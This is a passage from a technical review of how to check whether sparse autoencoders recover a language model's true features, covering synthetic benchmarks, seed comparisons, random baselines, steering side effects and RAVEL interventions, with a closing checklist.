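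Jerpelea and Ananthram earlier tried similar grouping methods on SAEs trained on vision models, without much success. Language models may be even harder, because many of their features occur together for semantic or grammatical reasons.

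## Checking that the recovered features are the right ones

The usual measure of a dictionary's quality is explained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstructions capture. It can be high even when the features are wrong. For example, the code √3 f4 − e3 reconstructs e1 + e2 exactly, and k-means explained most of the variance in a small language model's activations without adding features together.

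A large dictionary can explain much of the variance in activations even when its atoms aren't near the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on Gemma-2-2B with random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training. With 160 of its 73,728 latents active, it explained 43% of the variance.

The size of the dictionary can account for a figure like this. These activations have 2,304 entries, so the cosine between an activation and a random direction has a standard deviation of about 0.021. Out of 73,728 random directions, the 160 closest to the activation have an average cosine with it of about 0.066. Fitting those 160 together by least squares explains roughly 43% of the activation's squared length, even if the activation points in a random direction. The close match is partly luck, because real activations are not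 spread evenly, but the calculation shows that a moderate explained variance is weak evidence that the recovered features are the right ones.

### Synthetic data with known features

The first check is whether the method recovers features that a researcher planted. Learned atoms come in no particular order, so scoring starts by matching them to the true features. The simplest score averages each true feature's highest cosine similarity with any learned atom, but this can count one atom for several features. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

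Suppose a method returns four atoms for the four-feature example: e1 twice, e2, and one atom halfway between e3 and f4. The merged atom has a cosine of 0.89 with both e3 and f4, so the simple score is (1 + 1 + 0.89 + 0.89)/4 = 0.94. One-to-one matching must pair f4 with the spare copy of e1, and their cosine is 0.58, so the score falls to 0.87.

Even 0.87 overstates the match, because any two directions in three dimensions tend to have a fairly high cosine. It helps to compute the chance level first. For example, with 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, the atom nearest to any given feature has a cosine of about 0.35 with it.

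Directions, supports and coefficients need separate scores. With the true dictionary and the earlier JumpReLU encoder, whose threshold is 0.5, the directions score a perfect 1. Across the six activations that combine two features at strength 1, the encoder reports 21 active features, of which 12 are correct, so its recall is 100% and its precision is 57%. The coefficients of the two truly active features are correct for the three pairs without f4, but are 1.58 instead of 1 for the three pairs with it.

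Many studies score coefficients by their correlation with the true values. This misses shrinkage, because multiplying every coefficient by the same constant leaves the correlation unchanged. The average error of the coefficients would reveal the shrinkage.

The standard test in *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is active and its siblings are not. Features are also weakly correlated, and some are hundreds of times more common than others. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that a real model always has more features than an SAE has latents.

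No design came close to perfect recovery. Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores for directions and supports, with an F1 of about 0.88 at their best setting. Logistic regression trained on the true labels reached 0.97, so the activations contained enough information to do better. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision.

SAEs based on matching pursuit had the lowest reconstruction error but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well. Their encoder seems to use the overlaps between features to fit the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later reported average matched cosines between 0.56 and 0.79 for 35 SAEs of five designs on the same benchmark.

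Korznikov and colleagues used a more crowded test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

| SAE design | Explained variance, equally common features | Features recovered | Explained variance, mostly rare features | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | about 0.67 | 3 of 3,200 | 0.71 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.67 | almost none | 0.71 | 7–9% |
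| TopK | not stated | 99.9% | 0.71 | 43% |

The first three designs show that an SAE can explain a respectable share of the variance yet recover hardly any correct atoms. In the version with mostly rare features, the atoms that the SAEs did recover belonged almost entirely to the most common features. TopK's success in the first version shows that the data contained enough information to find the features.

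The training settings may explain part of the failure. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their SAEs on SynthSAEBench, where Matryoshka ranked last for recovering directions, although it had ranked first for Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. The two teams used different matching scores, but that difference alone seems unlikely to have reversed the ranking. Researchers should therefore try several training settings before rejecting a design.

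Failure on synthetic data is more informative than success. These benchmarks, like the synthetic test of block-sparse methods, follow the additive model by construction, so a method that does well on them could still fail on a network that breaks the model's assumptions.

### Training again with another seed

The true feature directions in a real network are unknown, but a researcher can train two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and compare them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

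SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents across seeds. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

The last figure shows that some latents are much more reproducible than others. If every latent had the same 58% chance of being absent from each of the eight other runs, only about 1% would be absent from all of them (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Instead, one group of latents seems to appear in most runs, and another seems to depend on the seed.

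The seed-dependent latents were harder to interpret on average, but many had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in the other SAE responded to something unrelated, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single run therefore misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones. Part of the seed dependence may come from how little the decoder directions move early in training. Korznikov and colleagues found that one SAE explained 82% of the variance after a tenth of the training steps, compared with 86% at the end. Many of its decoder directions still had a cosine of around 0.8 with their random starting directions.

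Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of activation space rather than a universal list of the model's features. But the earlier examples of circles and SVD showed that the amount of overlap doesn't prove whether a dictionary is right or wrong.

Checking that the seeds differed is also worthwhile. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, started from the same seed. Similarities between those SAEs may therefore come partly from their shared starting weights.

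### Random networks and random dictionaries

A good score is evidence for learned features only if a method without access to them scores worse. One way to test this is to remove what the network has learned. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of them with random weights. A language model described 100 latents per SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated that latent.

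In the larger models, these scores and the reconstruction measures were similar for trained and random networks. The scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector. This suggests that random networks score above chance because they still give the same token a fairly consistent activation, so an SAE can learn latents for individual tokens, which are easy to describe.

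The number of different tokens that activated a latent distinguished trained networks from random ones better. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. A researcher who finds similar scores on both kinds of network should check this number before claiming to have found abstract features.

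Other comparisons have favoured trained networks more clearly. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of one-layer transformers in which interpretability scores separated trained from random models, and they found a larger gap in their own smallest models. They also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is different because its concepts are already rare, and a random network may preserve that sparsity.

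The second kind of baseline keeps the trained network but restricts what the SAE can learn. Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three restricted versions. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well a classifier can predict a property, such as a text's language, from the one or five most relevant latents. Guessing would give 0.50.

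| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

This fixed decoder has random directions drawn to match the activations' covariance, so it explains more than the 43% mentioned earlier. Its probing accuracy with one latent is almost as high as the trained SAE's. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so an accuracy of 0.7 is weak evidence on its own. Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.88 for the SAE kept near its random start and 0.90 for the trained one.

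No single baseline tested by Korznikov and colleagues came close to trained SAEs on every measure, so they overstate their results when they describe the baselines as matching trained SAEs. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons across models and layers, and on probing with one latent in 21 of them.

The decoder kept near its random start is a less clean test than the fixed random decoder, because its atoms can still move toward features. Each atom must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which is almost perpendicular to any given feature. An atom made of 0.8 times its start plus 0.6 times a feature therefore satisfies the rule and has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a decoder has almost no chance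 of containing a given feature, but their calculation covers only exact alignment.

One could object that latents represent features in groups, so tests of single latents miss the benefit of training. Korznikov and colleagues reply that even with five latents, the best baseline's accuracy was only 3–8% lower, in relative terms, than the trained SAE's. This gap is modest, but in their table it is larger than the gap with one latent.

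In Chanin's results on synthetic data, SAEs with more accurate directions usually had better probing scores, with rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.76 for single features. This partly answers the sceptical reading of probing scores, since it shows that they are related to recovery, but the standard version of probing is noisy. Chanin estimates that two single-run scores for one latent must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different, and the gap between the trained SAE and the fixed random decoder is only 0.03.

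A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 needs a difference of only 0.004. Running the frozen baselines on it would be a fairer test of whether training helps. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the new method, repeating the comparison with several seeds, and looking at the gap on each measure separately. They present their work as a criticism of current evaluations, not of SAEs in general.

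### Several labelled concepts at once

A latent that detects one concept well may also respond to others, and testing one concept at a time can miss this. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,884 sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" is passive, past, neutral and news. They could also set the correlation between two labels, such as positive sentiment and science. They trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

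The first test measured how well each method detected the concepts. Classifiers trained on the labels did much better than SAE latents. Correlations above about 0.5 made most methods worse, including the classifiers. Most latents responded to only one concept, so judged by detection alone, the SAEs had separated the concepts fairly well. But each concept was spread over many latents, and classifiers kept improving until they could use about ten of them.

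The second test measured steering. For each concept value, such as past tense, Mueller and colleagues chose the latent with the largest estimated effect on a classifier at the model's last layer. They set that latent to five times its highest value in the training data and recorded how much the classifiers' log-probabilities changed. They summarised the results with two ratios:

- **Selectivity** is a latent's effect on its own concept value divided by the sum of its effects on other concepts.
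- **Independence** is the effect of a concept value's own latent divided by the sum of the effects that other concepts' latents have on that value.

For example, if steering towards the past tense changes the tense score by 2 and the scores for four values of other concepts by 1 each, selectivity is 2/4 = 0.5. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in all but one setting, where it reached 0.62. Side effects therefore typically added up to three or four times the intended effect, although each one could be smaller than it. Average independence was between 0.21 and 0.42. A few concepts did much better than these averages. The correlation between concepts in the training data made little consistent difference.

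Steering two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² between 0.93 and 1.00). But effects can be additive even when the latents aren't selective. Suppose one latent adds 3 to tense and 1 to sentiment, and another adds 2 to sentiment. Together they add 3 to each, so their effects are additive, but the first latent still changes sentiment when a researcher wants to change only tense.

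So the concepts were detected separately, but steering did not separate them. The experiment doesn't show that the models mix these concepts, since a classifier trained on one performed at chance on the others. The very high steering strength may have caused some of the side effects. Changing a single latent also gives only coarse control over a concept spread over ten latents. The researchers suggest that such concepts may have more than one dimension, which block-sparse methods could test.

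### Changing one feature and nothing else

The strictest check is to change one recovered feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes only in the intended way. In the four-feature example, removing e1 from e1 + e2 leaves e2. If the dictionary has a merged atom along (1,1,0) instead, removing it deletes both features.

Side effects can occur even when the atom is correct. Removing e1 from e1 + f4 lowers the dot product with f4 from 1.58 to 1, although f4 itself hasn't changed. A later layer that reads f4 with a dot product would respond to the drop. Recomputing the code after the change helps distinguish this interference from a merged atom.

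RAVEL, a benchmark in the SAEBench suite, tests whether SAE latents can be used to change one fact about an entity without changing others. To change the country of Paris, for example, a researcher encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE and trains a mask that selects which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

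A method that changes nothing would fail completely on the first part and do perfectly on the second, so it would score about 0.5. This baseline matters for the results of Korznikov and colleagues with BatchTopK SAEs:

| RAVEL score | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
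| Fixed random decoder | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In the last two columns, even the trained SAE scores barely above 0.5, so the similar scores don't show that random directions work as well as learned ones. One JumpReLU baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.49. In layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE clearly beat the fixed random decoder but not the one kept near its random start. This last result is harder to dismiss, though that decoder can partly align with real features.

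Reporting the two parts of the score separately would make such cases easier to recognise. Chanin ran the evaluation five times on a public SAE for the same Gemma layer and got an average combined score of 0.71, with little variation. The part that measures whether the target changes varied more. Two single runs had to differ by about 0.075 on that part for the difference to be reliable, compared with 0.004 on the combined score.

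Two other intervention tests in SAEBench are less trustworthy. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most to one classifier, such as one for a particular profession, and checks whether classifiers for other professions still work. At the usual setting of ten latents, Chanin found almost no rank correlation (−0.03) between this score and the recovery of true directions on synthetic data. When the test removed 50 or more latents, scores fell as SAEs trained longer.

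Spurious correlation removal measures whether deleting latents can remove an unwanted association from a classifier. An SAE with perfect directions and perfect codes scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends avoiding both tests. He could not check RAVEL the same way because it needs a real language model, so it is unknown how closely its score tracks the recovery of true features.

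### Checklist

| Question | Check | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Can the method recover features that are known to exist? | Synthetic data, with separate scores for directions, supports and coefficients | Good reconstruction, but matched cosines near chance or many false positives |
| Do the features depend on the starting weights? | A second run with a different seed | Few latents with a close counterpart |
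| Do the scores depend on what the network learned? | The same method on a network with random weights | Similar scores, with latents tied to single tokens |
| Do the learned directions matter? | An SAE with a fixed random decoder | A gap no larger than the noise |
| Does the method keep known concepts apart? | Several labelled concepts with controlled correlations | Latents that respond to two concepts, or concepts spread over many latents |
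| Can one feature change without the others? | An intervention that measures both intended and unintended effects | Large side effects, or a RAVEL score near 0.5 |
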